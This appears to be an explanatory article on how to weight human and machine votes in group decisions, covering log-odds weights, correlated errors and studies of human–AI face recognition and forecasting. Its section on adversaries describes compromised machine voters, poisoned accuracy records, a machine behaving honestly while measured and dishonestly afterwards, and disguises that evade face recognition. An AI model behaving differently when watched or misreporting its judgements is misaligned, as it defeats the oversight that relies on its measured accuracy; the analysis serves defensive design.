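# Weighting human and machine judgements in group decisions under attack

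## How separate judgements are combined into one decision

Judgement aggregation combines several separate opinions on a question into one answer. Courts do it with juries, hospitals with panels of physicians, and engineers with networks of sensors. In a growing number of these groups, some members are machines, such as an image classifier, a detector of forged video or a language model. There is reason to give a machine's vote more weight if it is more accurate than any single person in the group, and less if an outsider can manipulate it. There is fairly little theory for determining that weight, and most of it predates such machines.

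The simplest case is a yes-or-no question whose correct answer does not depend on the vote, such as whether two photographs show the same person. The theory does not cover matters of taste. Each member judges alone and casts one vote, which counts as +1 for yes and −1 for no. A rule multiplies each vote by a number called the member's weight, adds the products and compares the sum with a threshold. If the threshold is zero, the side with more total weight wins, and equal weights give ordinary majority voting.

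### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet gave the first formal argument for pooling votes in 1785. *Jury Theorems* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) gives the modern version, which assumes that every member has the same probability of being right, that this probability is above one half, and that whether one member is right is statistically independent of whether any other is. Under these assumptions, the majority of an odd-sized group is more likely to be right as the group grows, and its probability of being right approaches one.

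If three people are each independently right 70% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.7³, or 34.3%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 44.1%. Their majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. With five such people, the majority is right 83.7% of the time, and with seven, 87.4%. The effect reverses when each person is right less than half the time. If three people are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 35.2% of the time.

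Condorcet's conditions reappear almost unchanged in recent work on software agents. *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (2026), which develops a jury theorem for agents that differ in confidence, lists among the classical assumptions that all agents are equally accurate and that each chooses exactly one of two options. A mixed group of people and machines violates the equal-accuracy assumption. Suppose a machine that is right 85% of the time joins the three people, every vote counts the same, and a coin toss settles ties. The group of four is right 83.1% of the time, which is better than the people alone but worse than the machine alone, because equal voting gives the machine's more accurate judgement no extra weight.

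### The log-odds weight

Bayes' rule supplies better weights. Start with the odds that the answer is yes before anyone votes; if yes and no are equally likely, these are 1 to 1. Now a member who is right with probability p votes yes. Such a vote turns up with probability p when the answer is yes and with probability 1−p when it is no, so it multiplies the odds of yes by p/(1−p). A no vote divides the odds by the same number. If the members' errors are independent given the true answer, the factors from all the votes multiply together, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

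log-odds of yes after the vote = log of the prior odds + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, where wᵢ = ln(pᵢ/(1−pᵢ))

Here xᵢ is member i's vote, +1 or −1, and wᵢ is that member's log-odds weight. If yes and no are equally likely beforehand and both kinds of error are equally bad, the group should answer yes when the sum of wᵢxᵢ is above zero. A member who is right half the time has a weight of zero.

Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush proved this rule optimal in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). Berend and Kontorovich give a short proof in *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013). For any set of ballots, either the yes voters are right or the no voters are, and a rule can be right in only one of these cases. The sign of the weighted sum always matches the more probable case, so no other rule errs less often. The proof assumes that voters err independently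 and that the two answers have equal prior probabilities. Berend and Kontorovich regard only independence as a serious restriction, since anyone can estimate the prior probabilities from data.

In the running example each person has a weight of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, and the machine has a weight of ln(0.85/0.15), or 1.73. The machine and one person together outweigh the other two people, 2.58 to 1.69. Only all three people together can overrule the machine, 2.54 to 1.73. The group is thus right in two situations:

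- The machine is right and at least one person agrees with it: 0.85 × (1 − 0.3³) = 82.7%.
- The machine is wrong and all three people are right: 0.15 × 0.7³ = 5.1%.

The combined decision is therefore correct 87.9% of the time, slightly more often than a majority vote of seven people would be. It is also more accurate than the machine alone (85%) and the people's majority (78.4%). This is called complementarity, which means that a combined decision is more accurate than the alternatives it is compared with. Studies differ in which alternatives they choose, and a group can be more accurate than its people without being more accurate than its machine.

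If the machine's accuracy rises to 95%, its weight becomes 2.94, more than the three people's combined weight of 2.54. The machine is then a decisive member, meaning that its vote settles every decision however the people vote. This happens once its accuracy exceeds 92.7%, the level at which its odds of being right equal the product of the three people's odds, 12.7 to 1. The weighting is still correct, because if three unanimous people could overrule the 95% machine, the group would be right 94.2% of the time, slightly less often than the machine alone.

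A member's weight depends only on that member's accuracy, so nobody has to recompute it when others join or leave. However, its effect on the decision depends on the other members. Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei (2025), in *Who Reviews The Reviewers?*, point out that weights matter only by determining which coalitions can win. Small errors in the weights often change no decisions, and a group of five has only seven distinct weighted majority rules to choose from.

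### Prior odds, costs and the threshold

A threshold of zero suits a question on which yes and no are equally likely and the two possible errors equally bad. In general the group should answer yes when the weighted sum exceeds

ln((1−π)/π) + ln(cost of a false yes / cost of a false no)

where π is the probability of yes before the vote. Suppose only one item in ten is a yes and the errors cost the same. The threshold rises to ln 9, or 2.20. The three people and the 85% machine now reach it only if the machine and at least two of the people vote yes. Three people voting yes against the machine produce a sum of 0.81 and fail, so the machine holds a veto over every yes without any change in its weight. If a false no is nine times as costly as a false yes, the second term cancels the first and the threshold returns to zero.

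A member's accuracy can also differ between cases where the right answer is yes and cases where it is no. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2007), in *First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees*, give the example of a physician who relies on a test that over-diagnoses a condition, and so identifies most patients who have it but misjudges many who do not. They prove that a weighted vote with a suitable threshold is still the best rule for such members. Engineers call the corresponding formula the Chair–Varshney rule. *Heart Rate Variability and Respiration Signal as Diagnostic Tools* (2016), a study of sepsis detection in newborn infants, writes it with one weight for a detector's yes and another for its no. If a detector misses 10% of true cases and raises a false alarm on 30% of the rest, its yes has a weight of ln(0.9/0.3), or 1.10, and its no has a larger weight of ln(0.7/0.1), or 1.95.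 The rule requires knowing the error rates, the prior and the seriousness of each kind of error in advance, as *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) notes.

A badly chosen voting threshold can make a group less accurate even when its members are honest and equally skilled. Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues (2019), in *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems*, simulated groups whose members had each adjusted their judgement to a 70% chance that yes was correct. Under simple majority, larger groups drifted towards 70% accuracy, worse than a single member. When a yes required three quarters of the votes, accuracy climbed towards 100%. The required share of votes has to lie between the rate at which members vote yes when the answer is no and the rate at which they vote yes when it is yes, a range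 that does not always include one half.

### Votes that share their errors

Combining judgements relies more on the assumption of independence than on any other. A secret ballot does not guarantee independence, because members who never speak to each other may still have read the same misleading report. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, methods and working conditions as common causes that make members right or wrong together. The tendency of two members to be wrong on the same items is called error correlation.

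A small change to the running example shows how shared evidence can reduce the group's accuracy. Each person is still right 70% of the time overall, but one item in six now carries misleading evidence that all three people read. Each person is right 20% of the time on those items and 80% of the time on the others, with independent errors within each kind of item. The majority of three is now right 76.4% of the time instead of 78.4%. The loss is greater in larger groups. If all errors were independent, accuracy would approach 100% as the group grew, but here it cannot exceed 83.3%, the share of items without misleading evidence, because the added voters rely on the same bad source.

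Correlation also changes the weights. If three people's errors are independent, their agreement makes their answer 12.7 times as likely as the alternative. With the shared bad evidence the figure falls to 4.7, since they may agree only because all three read the same thing. Their joint weight drops from 2.54 to 1.54, below the machine's 1.73. If the machine draws on other evidence, its vote should then prevail even against all three people, although its accuracy is still 85%. A machine's vote should count for less when its errors coincide with the people's, as should a second machine's when it fails on the same items as the first. Researchers have estimated such correlations between people and machines from data, and these estimates matter to the weights as much as the accuracies do.

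### A machine under an adversary's control

The discussion so far assumes that every member wants the group to be right. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich prove that, under the best weighted rule, members who share this aim gain nothing by voting against their own opinion. An adversary has a different aim. A member whose reports an adversary controls is called compromised, or Byzantine in the engineering literature.

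If an adversary makes a machine that is normally right 85% of the time wrong on every item, and the group keeps its old weights, the group is right only when all three people are right, which happens 34.3% of the time. Without the machine, the three people together would be right 78.4% of the time. An adversary who does not know the correct answers does less harm. If that adversary reverses every machine judgement, the machine is right 15% of the time and the group is right about 44% of the time.

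A group that cannot tell whether its machine is compromised may still be able to estimate the probability, q, that it is. Suppose that compromise is independent of the item and that a compromised machine is always wrong. If an uncompromised machine is right with probability 0.85, the machine's report is right with probability 0.85(1−q). The group can use this effective accuracy in Bayes' rule, because the rule depends only on how often the report is right. *Byzantine Attacks in RIS-Enhanced Cooperative Spectrum Sensing* (2025), a study of radios that vote on whether a frequency is in use, handles unidentified attackers similarly, with the centre that collects the votes treating every radio as compromised with a known probability.

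| Chance of compromise, q | Effective accuracy | Recomputed weight | Group right, original weights | Group right, recomputed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85.0% | 1.73 | 87.9% | 87.9% |
| 10% | 76.5% | 1.18 | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| 17.6% | 70.0% | 0.85 | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| 25% | 63.8% | 0.56 | 74.5% | 78.4% |
| 50% | 42.5% | −0.30 | 61.1% | 78.4% |

At a q of about 17.6%, the machine's effective accuracy falls to 70%, the same as one person's, and the original weights stop beating the people alone. Above 70% accuracy, the machine should settle a two-to-one split among the people. Below 70%, its recomputed weight is smaller than any one person's, so a two-person majority always prevails, whatever the machine's vote. As q rises to 17.6%, the recomputed weight falls steadily but changes no decision, so the discount protects this group only by removing the machine from the decision.

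The discount is needed at a much lower q when the machine's vote is decisive. If the machine is 95% accurate, a q of 2.4% brings its effective accuracy below the 92.7% crossover, and three unanimous people should then be able to overrule it. Letting them do so lowers the group's accuracy by less than one percentage point if the machine is honest. If the machine is compromised and always wrong, the group is right 34.3% of the time instead of never.

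Abramowitz and colleagues give a similar example with five experts. Three are right 60% of the time, one 70% and one 90%. Log-odds weights let the best expert decide alone, so the group is right 90% of the time. A poor judge of the experts' ability would assign flatter weights, which would let the other four jointly overrule the best, and accuracy would be 89.8%. Equal votes give 82%. If the best expert always voted wrongly, accuracy would be 0% with log-odds weights, 15% with the flatter weights and 52% with equal votes. The flatter weights therefore give some protection while lowering accuracy by only 0.2 points when everyone is honest. Equal votes give much more protection but lower it by eight points. *Designing Stable Elections* (2020) contains a general result in favour of equal votes. It considers an adversary who can change a fixed number of votes. Among rules that treat two candidates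 evenly, majority voting has the fewest combinations of ballots in which that adversary can change the winner. But the result counts every combination equally, regardless of who is likely to be right.

When the machine's effective accuracy is below 50%, its weight in the table is negative, so the group should treat its yes as evidence for no. Abramowitz and colleagues defend negative weights for cases such as a sensor that has drifted until it is reliably wrong. Negative weights are dangerous against an adversary, who can learn of them and have the machine report the truth, pushing the group toward the wrong answer. Rounding negative weights up to zero prevents this.

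The discount also assumes that attacks are independent of the item. The machine's vote affects the decision only when the people split two to one, which happens on 63% of items. Suppose the adversary can predict both these splits and when the machine would be right, and corrupts only split items that the machine would have got right, until 10% of all items are corrupted. The machine's accuracy falls to 75% overall and to 69% on the split items. The formula still gives it a weight of 1.10, and a group with an independent 75% machine would be right 81.6% of the time. But because every corrupted item turns a correct decision into a wrong one, this group is right only 77.9% of the time, which is worse than the people would do without a machine.

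An average over all items cannot reveal an attack on a single decision, because the adversary can leave the machine's other judgements untouched. It therefore cannot protect a group for which that decision matters more than the rest. The radio study avoids this problem by assuming that attackers do not actively oppose the centre. Other work on sensor networks lets attackers choose their strategy to counter the rule for combining judgements.

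### Four points of attack

An attacker can influence the group's decision by controlling the machine. There are three other ways to do so, and weights protect against each to a different degree.

An adversary can corrupt the evidence that members read without compromising the members themselves. If only the machine reads the altered material, such as an image file with changes people cannot see, the effect on those items is similar to that of a compromised machine. If everyone reads it, all the members fail together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a witness who seems honest but lies, which makes usually competent jurors wrong more often than right. If the altered evidence reverses everyone's accuracy, so that the people are right 30% of the time and the machine 15%, the weighted vote is right 12% of the time. The vote is less accurate than any single member because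 pooling magnifies shared errors as well as shared insights, and changing the weights does not help as long as they all stay positive.

The adversary can instead take over a member, by altering the machine's software or bribing a person. The harm then depends on that member's weight. In the running example, one person who always votes wrongly lowers the group's accuracy from 87.9% to 77.4%, while a machine that always votes wrongly lowers it to 34.3%. Limiting the weight of any one member therefore defends against this attack. It is the simplest form of robust aggregation, which uses combining rules whose error stays bounded when a limited share of the reports is arbitrary.

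The machine's advice is often a common cue, meaning information that several members see before they judge. People who see it may follow it against their own evidence, which is called automation bias. One classical model of dependent voters has an opinion leader whom each of the others copies with some probability. If the machine is the leader and each person copies it half the time, each person is right only 35% of the time when the adversary makes the machine wrong. The weighted vote is then right 4.3% of the time, and the people's majority is right only 28.2% of the time even if the group discards the machine's vote. The machine's formal weight therefore no longer measures its influence. Without an attack, copying would look like an improvement because it would raise each person's accuracy from 70% to 77.5%. A group that set weights from accuracy would then give people more weight even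 though their judgements were less independent.

The last target is the record from which the group learns the weights. Nobody knows a member's true accuracy p in practice, so the group usually estimates it as the share of past items the member got right. Suppose the record shows the machine right on 43 of 50 items. An adversary who alters four entries can raise this to 47, which gives the machine an apparent accuracy of 94% and a weight of 2.75, enough to make it decisive. A short perfect record is worse, because the formula then gives an infinite weight. Berend and Kontorovich analyse a cruder weight for small samples, the estimated accuracy minus one half. This weight can never exceed 0.5, while three people at 70% have a combined weight of 0.6, so no record could make the machine decisive in this group. However, the rule cannot take full advantage of one excellent member.

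The record of past accuracy can also be misleading even if every entry is true. A machine may give honest judgements while the group is measuring its accuracy and dishonest ones afterwards. Distribution shift causes a similar error without an adversary, because the cases the group is now deciding differ from those on which it measured accuracy.

Some groups never learn the correct answers and have to build the record from their own decisions. *A Message Passing Approach for Decision Fusion in Adversarial Multi-Sensor Networks* (2017) describes a method that finds compromised sensors by counting how often each one's reports differ from the network's overall decision. This works as long as the decisions are mostly right. In the running example, with the original weights and a machine that is wrong on every item, the machine agrees with the group's decision 65.7% of the time and each person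 64.3%, so the compromised machine appears to be the most reliable of the four members.

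## A face-recognition network voting alongside people

The running example used invented accuracies. *Cyborg groups enhance face recognition in crowded environments* (Valeriani and Poli, 2019) measured real ones in an early experiment that counted a machine as one voter in a group of people. Ten participants and a neural network searched the same 288 security-camera images for a target face. Each image showed two to eleven people indoors, and a quarter contained the target. The participants memorised the target's face, saw each image for 300 ms and answered "target" or "no target". They worked alone and never saw the network's answers.

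| Voter | Accuracy | Sensitivity (target images answered "target") | Specificity (other images answered "no target") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average participant | 72.3% | 56.9% | 77.4% |
| Network | 84.4% | 41.7% | 98.6% |
| Always "no target" | 75.0% | 0% | 100% |

A voter who always answered "no target" would be right more often than the average participant, though participants' accuracy ranged from 52.8% to 92.4% and two of them beat the network. The network was 9.4 percentage points more accurate than such a voter, but it missed the target in 42 of the 72 images that contained one, while raising only three false alarms. Valeriani and Poli had set its threshold to maximise accuracy, which favours "no target" when most images have none. A threshold that gave more importance to finding targets raised sensitivity only to 48.6%, still below the average participant's.

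These rates imply very different weights for the network's two answers. Under the Chair–Varshney rule, its "target" has a weight of 3.40 and its "no target" a weight of 0.53. The 3.40 is a rough figure because it is based on only three false alarms. The average participant's weights are 0.92 for "target" and 0.59 for "no target". The network's "no target" should therefore count for slightly less than the average participant's, even though the network is more accurate overall. None of the voting rules in the study gives a voter's two answers different weights.

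The network had earlier scored 99.38% on a standard benchmark, Labeled Faces in the Wild. A group that relied on that figure would give the network a log-odds weight of 5.08, more than five average participants combined. The network was less accurate on the crowd images, an example of distribution shift, and its accuracy there supports a weight of only 1.69.

### Weights from brain signals and from distances

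Valeriani and Poli compared equal votes with confidence weighting, which sets each member's weight for each decision by how sure that member is. They did not use people's reported confidence, because an earlier analysis had found it less accurate than an estimate from brain signals. Poli, Valeriani and Cinel (2014), in *Collaborative Brain-Computer Interface for Aiding Decision-Making*, had already weighted people's votes by brain signals and response times in a shape-matching task.

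Each person has a separate decoder, which learns as follows:

1. Electrodes at 64 points on the scalp record the person's brain activity. The decoder uses the 1.5 seconds that begin one second before the mouse click.
2. Each recording in the training set gets the label "correct" or "incorrect", depending on whether the person's answer was right. The label does not depend on whether the target was present.
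3. A filter finds the combinations of electrodes whose signal strength differs most between correct and incorrect answers.
4. Logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, converts the filtered signal into the probability that the person is right. This probability is the weight of the vote.

Valeriani and Poli trained each decoder on 252 images and tested it on the other 36, repeating this until every image had been used for testing. Each person's decoder must be trained on images whose correct answers are known. The decoders also learn from mistakes people made because they saw an image too briefly, and these may not resemble the mistakes of people who have been misled.

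The median weight was 0.850 for right answers and 0.747 for wrong ones, so a typical wrong vote counted for 88% as much as a typical right one. Log-odds weights for the same two probabilities would be 1.73 and 1.08, a much larger gap. Using probabilities as weights also gives half a vote to someone who is only guessing, but it caps every weight at 1, so one very confident member cannot outvote two moderately confident ones.

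The network's weight comes from a different calculation. The network converts each face into a list of 128 numbers, called an encoding, and measures the distance d between that encoding and the target's. If an image contains several faces, only the smallest distance counts. The network votes "target" if d is below a threshold t and "no target" otherwise, with the weight

w = 2/(1 + e^(−10(t−d)/t)) − 1 if d < t

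w = 2/(1 + e^(−10(d−t)/(1−t))) − 1 if d ≥ t

The average threshold was 0.526. Three images from the study show how the weight changes:

| Distance d | Network's vote | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.301 | Target | 0.97 |
| 0.535 | No target | 0.09 |
| 0.750 | No target | 0.98 |

The weight is small near the threshold and approaches 1 farther from it in either direction. If the software finds no face, the weight is zero and the people decide.

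A person's weight is an estimated probability, whereas the network's is a rescaled distance. The distance formula doesn't ensure that the network's weight is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. The network's median weight was 0.834 when it was right and 0.793 when it was wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. Valeriani and Poli note that if one person and the network disagree, the person's vote will probably prevail, which they think may make people more willing to accept the arrangement. But the network is right more often than the average person. In groups of one person and the network, confidence weights were not measurably better than settling disagreements by coin toss.

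Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, rescaled a network's similarity scores to the range of people's ratings, then averaged the network's scores with those of each of 73 people on 84 pairs of faces. They measured accuracy by AUC, for which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average generally beat the better of the two only if their accuracies were close. It could include a person whose AUC was up to 0.092 below the network's 0.947 and still improve on the network alone, but most people below that range made the result worse. This fits the theory, in which equal weights are right only for members of similar accuracy. Phillips and colleagues chose the 0.092 limit using the same data on which they tested it, so it may not hold elsewhere.

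### Five ways to form a group decision

Valeriani and Poli tested five rules on groups of up to ten people. The group sizes in the table count only the people.

| Rule | How votes count | Accuracy compared with the other rules |
|---|---|---|
| People, equal votes | One vote each, with ties settled at random | Lowest at every size |
| People, confidence weights | Each vote has its brain-signal weight | Higher than people and network with equal votes in groups of 8 and 9 |
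| People and network, equal votes | The network has one vote, like each person | Higher than people with confidence weights in groups of 2 to 6 |
| People and network, confidence weights | Each person and the network have their own confidence weights | Highest from 3 people upward; level with equal votes at 2 |
| Person–network pairs | Each person forms a confidence-weighted pair with the network, and the pairs vote equally | Lower than people and network with confidence weights at every size tested |

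With equal votes, the average pair of people is exactly as accurate as the average individual, 72.3%, because a coin toss settles their disagreements. Adding the network raised accuracy by more than 10% in pairs but only 2–3% in the largest groups. An equally weighted network can affect the outcome only if the people are tied or one vote apart, which happens less often as the group grows. Confidence weights adjust every person's vote, which helps explain why they did better than the equally weighted network in groups of eight and nine.

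Confidence weights also break ties. Valeriani, Cinel and Poli (2017), in *Group Augmentation in Realistic Visual-Search Decisions via a Hybrid Brain-Computer Interface*, had people look for a polar bear among penguins. In one experiment, weights from brain signals and response times beat majority voting in even-sized groups but only matched it in groups of five, seven and nine. Bhattacharyya, Valeriani and colleagues (2021), in *Anytime collaborative brain–computer interfaces for enhancing perceptual group decision-making*, also found larger gains in even-sized groups. In their groups of two to eight, weights that combined brain signals, response times and reported confidence did better than a rule that makes the group's most accurate person a decisive member.

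These weights depend on the member and the decision, but not on who else is in the group. Salvatore, Valeriani and colleagues (2022), in *Optimized Collaborative Brain-Computer Interfaces for Enhancing Face Recognition*, also tailored the weights to each group. Their groups, drawn from ten people, were more accurate than groups using other brain-signal weights. They recommend the method for stable teams, where optimising for one group can be worthwhile.

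The network was useful partly because it made different mistakes from the people. On average, two participants gave different answers on 30.7% of images, and a participant and the network on 28.9%. These figures can't be compared directly because the network's error rates differ from the people's. If errors had been independent given the true answer, two participants would have disagreed on about 39% of images, and a participant and the network on about 30%. The participants therefore shared many errors with each other but few with the network. In 39% of the target images, more than half of the participants missed the target. The psychologist David White, who was not involved in the study, said in Inside Science's *Humans and Machines Can Work Together To Better Recognize Faces* (2019) that people and algorithms seemed to use different strategies.

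Shared misses also limited the larger groups. Their sensitivity levelled off near the average participant's 56.9%, and a group with that sensitivity would be right on about 89% of images even with no false alarms. Valeriani and Poli claim accuracy gains of "up to 35%" in their abstract, which is hard to reconcile with 89%. An accuracy 35% above the average participant's would be 97.6%, and 35% above the network's would exceed 100%. They may mean a reduction in errors. To show that people and the network complement each other, they compare groups with the network, the average participant and equally large groups of people, but not with the best participant, who was right 92.4% of the time and may have beaten the average large group.

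### Groups that existed only on a computer

The ten participants never worked as a group. Valeriani and Poli combined the stored answers afterwards into every possible group, from 45 pairs and 120 groups of three up to a single group of ten. This compares voting rules fairly, because each rule receives the same votes, but it is weaker evidence about how the rules would work for other people. Each participant belongs to half of the 252 groups of five, so these groups are far from independent, and the study's very small p-values overstate the evidence. The images also overlap, because they show 96 moments from three camera angles each, and only two people served as targets.

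Stored votes also cannot show what happens when members influence each other. In the polar bear study, Valeriani and colleagues let some pairs see each other's answers and confidence before answering again. Their error rates were almost 50% higher than those of people who did not communicate, and their reported confidence no longer predicted who was right. In *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, Carragher and Hancock (2022) gave people a simulated face-recognition system's answers as advice. This helped, but people remained less accurate than the system alone because they overruled many of its correct answers and often failed to correct its errors. A separate vote avoids this problem because people vote before seeing the machine's answer.

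### A target who evades recognition

Valeriani and Poli did not test people who were trying to avoid recognition, but their formula implies a weakness to disguises. If a disguise gives the target's face a large distance d from the reference photograph, and every other face in the image is also distant, the network votes "no target" with nearly full weight, because the formula treats a large distance as strong evidence that the target is absent.

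Suppose two people in a group of three recognise the target and the third does not. If each has the median weight for a right or wrong answer, the two who are right have a combined weight of 1.70 and the third has 0.75, so without the network the group answers correctly. At a distance (d) of 0.750, the network adds 0.98 to the wrong side, which then wins by 1.73 to 1.70. The network overturns the correct majority once d exceeds about 0.70. If a disguise only just crossed the threshold, with d at 0.535, the network would add only 0.09 and the majority would still win. A more effective disguise therefore also further reduces the influence of the people who saw through it.

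The person–network pairs are even more vulnerable, because the network is in every pair. If its weight is 0.98 and each person's is 0.85, the network outvotes its partner whenever they disagree, so ten people who all recognised the target would lose by ten pairs to none if the network missed it. If the network were a single voter, they would win by 8.5 to 0.98. The study's data show a milder version of this problem even without disguise, since the sensitivity of the paired groups fell as they grew.

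Setting the network's weight to zero when it finds no face offers little protection in a crowd. If the target covers their face so the software cannot detect it, the network still measures the other faces. Unless one resembles the target, it again votes "no target" with high confidence.

Separate weights for "target" and "no target" votes would reduce the danger. If errors are independent, the study's average rates give the two people who recognised the target a combined weight of 1.85, against 1.11 for the third person and the network. The difference of 0.74 is still below the threshold of 1.10 for images of which only a quarter contain a target, when both errors are equally serious. If missing a target is three times as serious as a false alarm, the threshold falls to zero and the two people outvote the other two. Even a weight of 0.53 for the network's "no target" vote is too high for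 people in disguise, because it reflects how often the network found targets who were not hiding. If a disguise reduced the network's detection rate to its false-alarm rate of 1.4%, its "no target" vote would carry no information about that person and should have a weight of zero.

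## Learning the weights for image classification and study prediction

Valeriani and Poli calculated the person's weight and the network's weight with unrelated formulas, and neither accounted for mistakes the two shared. A group that knows the answers to enough past items can jointly estimate how accurate each member is, how informative its confidence is, and how often it errs on the same items as the others. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, built a full probability model to do this. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, replaced that model with a short regression formula and tested it on some of the same images.

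### A joint model of human and machine scores

Steyvers and colleagues distorted 1,200 photographs with four levels of visual noise, and 145 people sorted the results into 16 categories such as bear, boat and oven. After each choice, people rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition networks classified the same images and reported a probability for every category. The model links these answers as follows:

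1. For each category, the person and the machine each have a hidden score for how strongly the image seems to belong there. The two scores come from a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ.
2. The correct category has a higher average score than the others. The size of this gap, in standard deviations, is the member's ability, d.
3. The machine's scores become the probabilities it reports. The person's scores lead, with some randomness, to one chosen category and one confidence rating.

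Steyvers and colleagues fitted the model to images with known answers and tested it on images they had held back. They estimated ρ at about 0.4 between a person and a machine, about 0.7 between two people, and between 0.65 and 0.75 between two machines. These correlations are between hidden scores rather than votes, but they can be read the same way. People tended to find the same images confusing, and so did networks, but the images that confused people overlapped less with those that confused networks. The model uses one set of values for all the people, because few of them judged enough images to have their own.

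The model also gives a condition for complementarity. Steyvers and colleagues compare a person–machine pair with a pair of people and a pair of machines, which is a harder test than comparing it with one of each. The combined ability r of each pair is:

person and machine: r = √[(d_H² + d_M² − 2ρ_HM·d_H·d_M) / (1 − ρ_HM²)]

two people: r = d_H·√[2 / (1 + ρ_HH)]

two machines: r = d_M·√[2 / (1 + ρ_MM)]

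The pair with the largest r is the most accurate. If a person and a machine both have an ability of 1, and the correlations are 0.4 for the mixed pair and 0.7 for the others, the mixed pair has an r of 1.20 and the others 1.08. The mixed pair stays the most accurate until one member's ability is about 1.27 times the other's. On a yes-or-no question, if the person is right 70% of the time, the mixed pair is the most accurate only when the machine is right between 66% and 75% of the time. If the machine is better than that, pairing it with a second machine is more accurate than pairing it with the person. If ρ_HM were zero, the range would widen to between 59% and 89%. Steyvers and colleagues found a similarly narrow range when they compared 320 combinations of networks, noise levels and amounts of training.

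A person outside this band can still improve on the machine alone when given little weight. The best weights for the hidden scores are proportional to d_H − ρ·d_M for the person and d_M − ρ·d_H for the machine. If the machine has twice the person's ability and their errors are independent, it should have twice the weight. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, it should have eight times the weight, because the machine's score already contains much of what the person's score would add. At the same correlation, the person's weight falls to zero when the machine has 2.5 times the person's ability.

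Confidence helped too. The accuracies below are for person–machine pairs, averaged over the five networks.

| Information the model used | Lowest noise | Highest noise |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 89.5% | 63.6% |
| Choices and human confidence | 90.3% | 68.6% |
| Choices and machine confidence | 92.5% | 70.7% |
| Choices and both kinds of confidence | 92.7% | 72.2% |
| All of these, with a correction for errors typical of each category | 93.3% | 74.8% |

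Machine confidence was more useful than human confidence, probably because each network rated all 16 categories while each person rated only the one they chose.

### Weights from logistic regression

The full model is slow to compute and awkward to extend beyond two members. Yáñez and colleagues turn each member's answer into a single number x instead. Its size is the member's confidence, and its sign is positive if the member chose the first option and negative otherwise. The probability that the first option is correct is then

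p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = β_I + β_H·x_H + β_M·x_M

Logistic regression finds the values of β that best fit past items with known answers. β_H and β_M are the weights of the person and the machine, and β_I corrects for any overall bias towards one option. Each additional member adds one term. If every confidence equals 1 and errors are independent, the fitted β is the log-odds weight. If two members often make the same mistakes, the fit gives them less combined weight than their separate accuracies would justify.

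Suppose the fit gives β_I = 0, β_H = 1.5 and β_M = 2.5, with confidence running from 0 to 1. A person chooses the first option with confidence 0.9, which adds 1.35 to the sum. The machine chooses the second with confidence 0.2, which adds −0.5. The sum is 0.85, so the first option has a 70% chance of being right and the group chooses it, although the machine has the larger β. The group would choose the second option if the machine's confidence were above 0.54.

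Without confidence, every x is +1 or −1, so the member of a pair with the larger β decides every disagreement. On a two-option question, the pair is then no more accurate than that member alone. A less accurate person can therefore improve such a pair only through confidence. In larger teams, the person can also help by settling disagreements between machines.

Yáñez and colleagues first tested the formula on the noisiest images, where most networks were more accurate than people. Adding a person improved every team of one or two networks. But when the researchers set all confidences to 1 and refitted the weights, teams with a person did just as well (p = 0.77), and teams of only networks did better.

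The second test used BrainBench, in which each question shows two versions of a published neuroscience abstract, one with altered results, and the task is to identify the original. Yáñez and colleagues used 100 questions written with help from the language model GPT-4, 503 answers from 171 neuroscience experts, and three sizes of Llama 2, an early open language model. Llama 2 chose the version with the lower perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model. Its confidence was the difference between the two perplexities.

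The three models were slightly more accurate than the experts. Adding a person still improved every team of models, and a person helped a model more than a second model did. This time the gain depended on confidence. When Yáñez and colleagues removed confidence, teams with a person were no longer reliably better than teams without one (p = 0.36).

They explain the difference by calibration. On BrainBench, both the experts and the models were right more often when they were more confident. The image networks gave high probabilities to most of their choices, so the size of x was a poor indicator of whether a network was right. Calibration in this sense requires only that accuracy rise with confidence, which is a looser standard than a match between stated confidence and actual frequency. The looser standard is enough here because β rescales each member's confidence, which corrects for a member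 who is always overconfident by the same factor.

Calibration may not be the whole explanation, since Steyvers and colleagues did gain from machine confidence on these images, with a model that used all 16 probabilities. The regression gives each category that the network did not choose a value of minus its probability, so a close runner-up at 40% is penalised more than a category at 1%. That would lose useful information, and it can't happen with only two options.

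The conditions also favoured the people. Yáñez and colleagues chose the GPT-4 questions because the gap between people and models was smaller on them, and avoided the strongest models because a much better model leaves people little to add. Each expert answered only three questions, so the formula weights experts as a class and cannot give the best ones more weight.

### Tests with newer language models

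More recent results are less encouraging. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports a tournament in which people and language models predicted the success of new ventures before the outcomes were known. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, predicted the outcomes better than any combination of a person and a model, including its own combination with the best human expert. Mixing strong forecasters with weaker ones generally made the predictions worse. Only the pair of Gemini and GPT-5 Mini did better than Gemini alone, and the improvement was marginal.

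Newer models' stated confidence is inaccurate but still useful. *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd* (2026) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for numerical estimates with ranges that should have contained the true value 90% of the time. The actual share varied from 23% to 100% and was usually below 90%, but the models gave wider ranges when their errors were larger. The rank correlation between width and error was 0.57 for GPT-5 but only 0.28 for Gemini. A regression can correct ranges that are consistently too narrow, but it helps less when confidence is only weakly related to error, so Gemini's confidence should affect its weight less than GPT-5's does.

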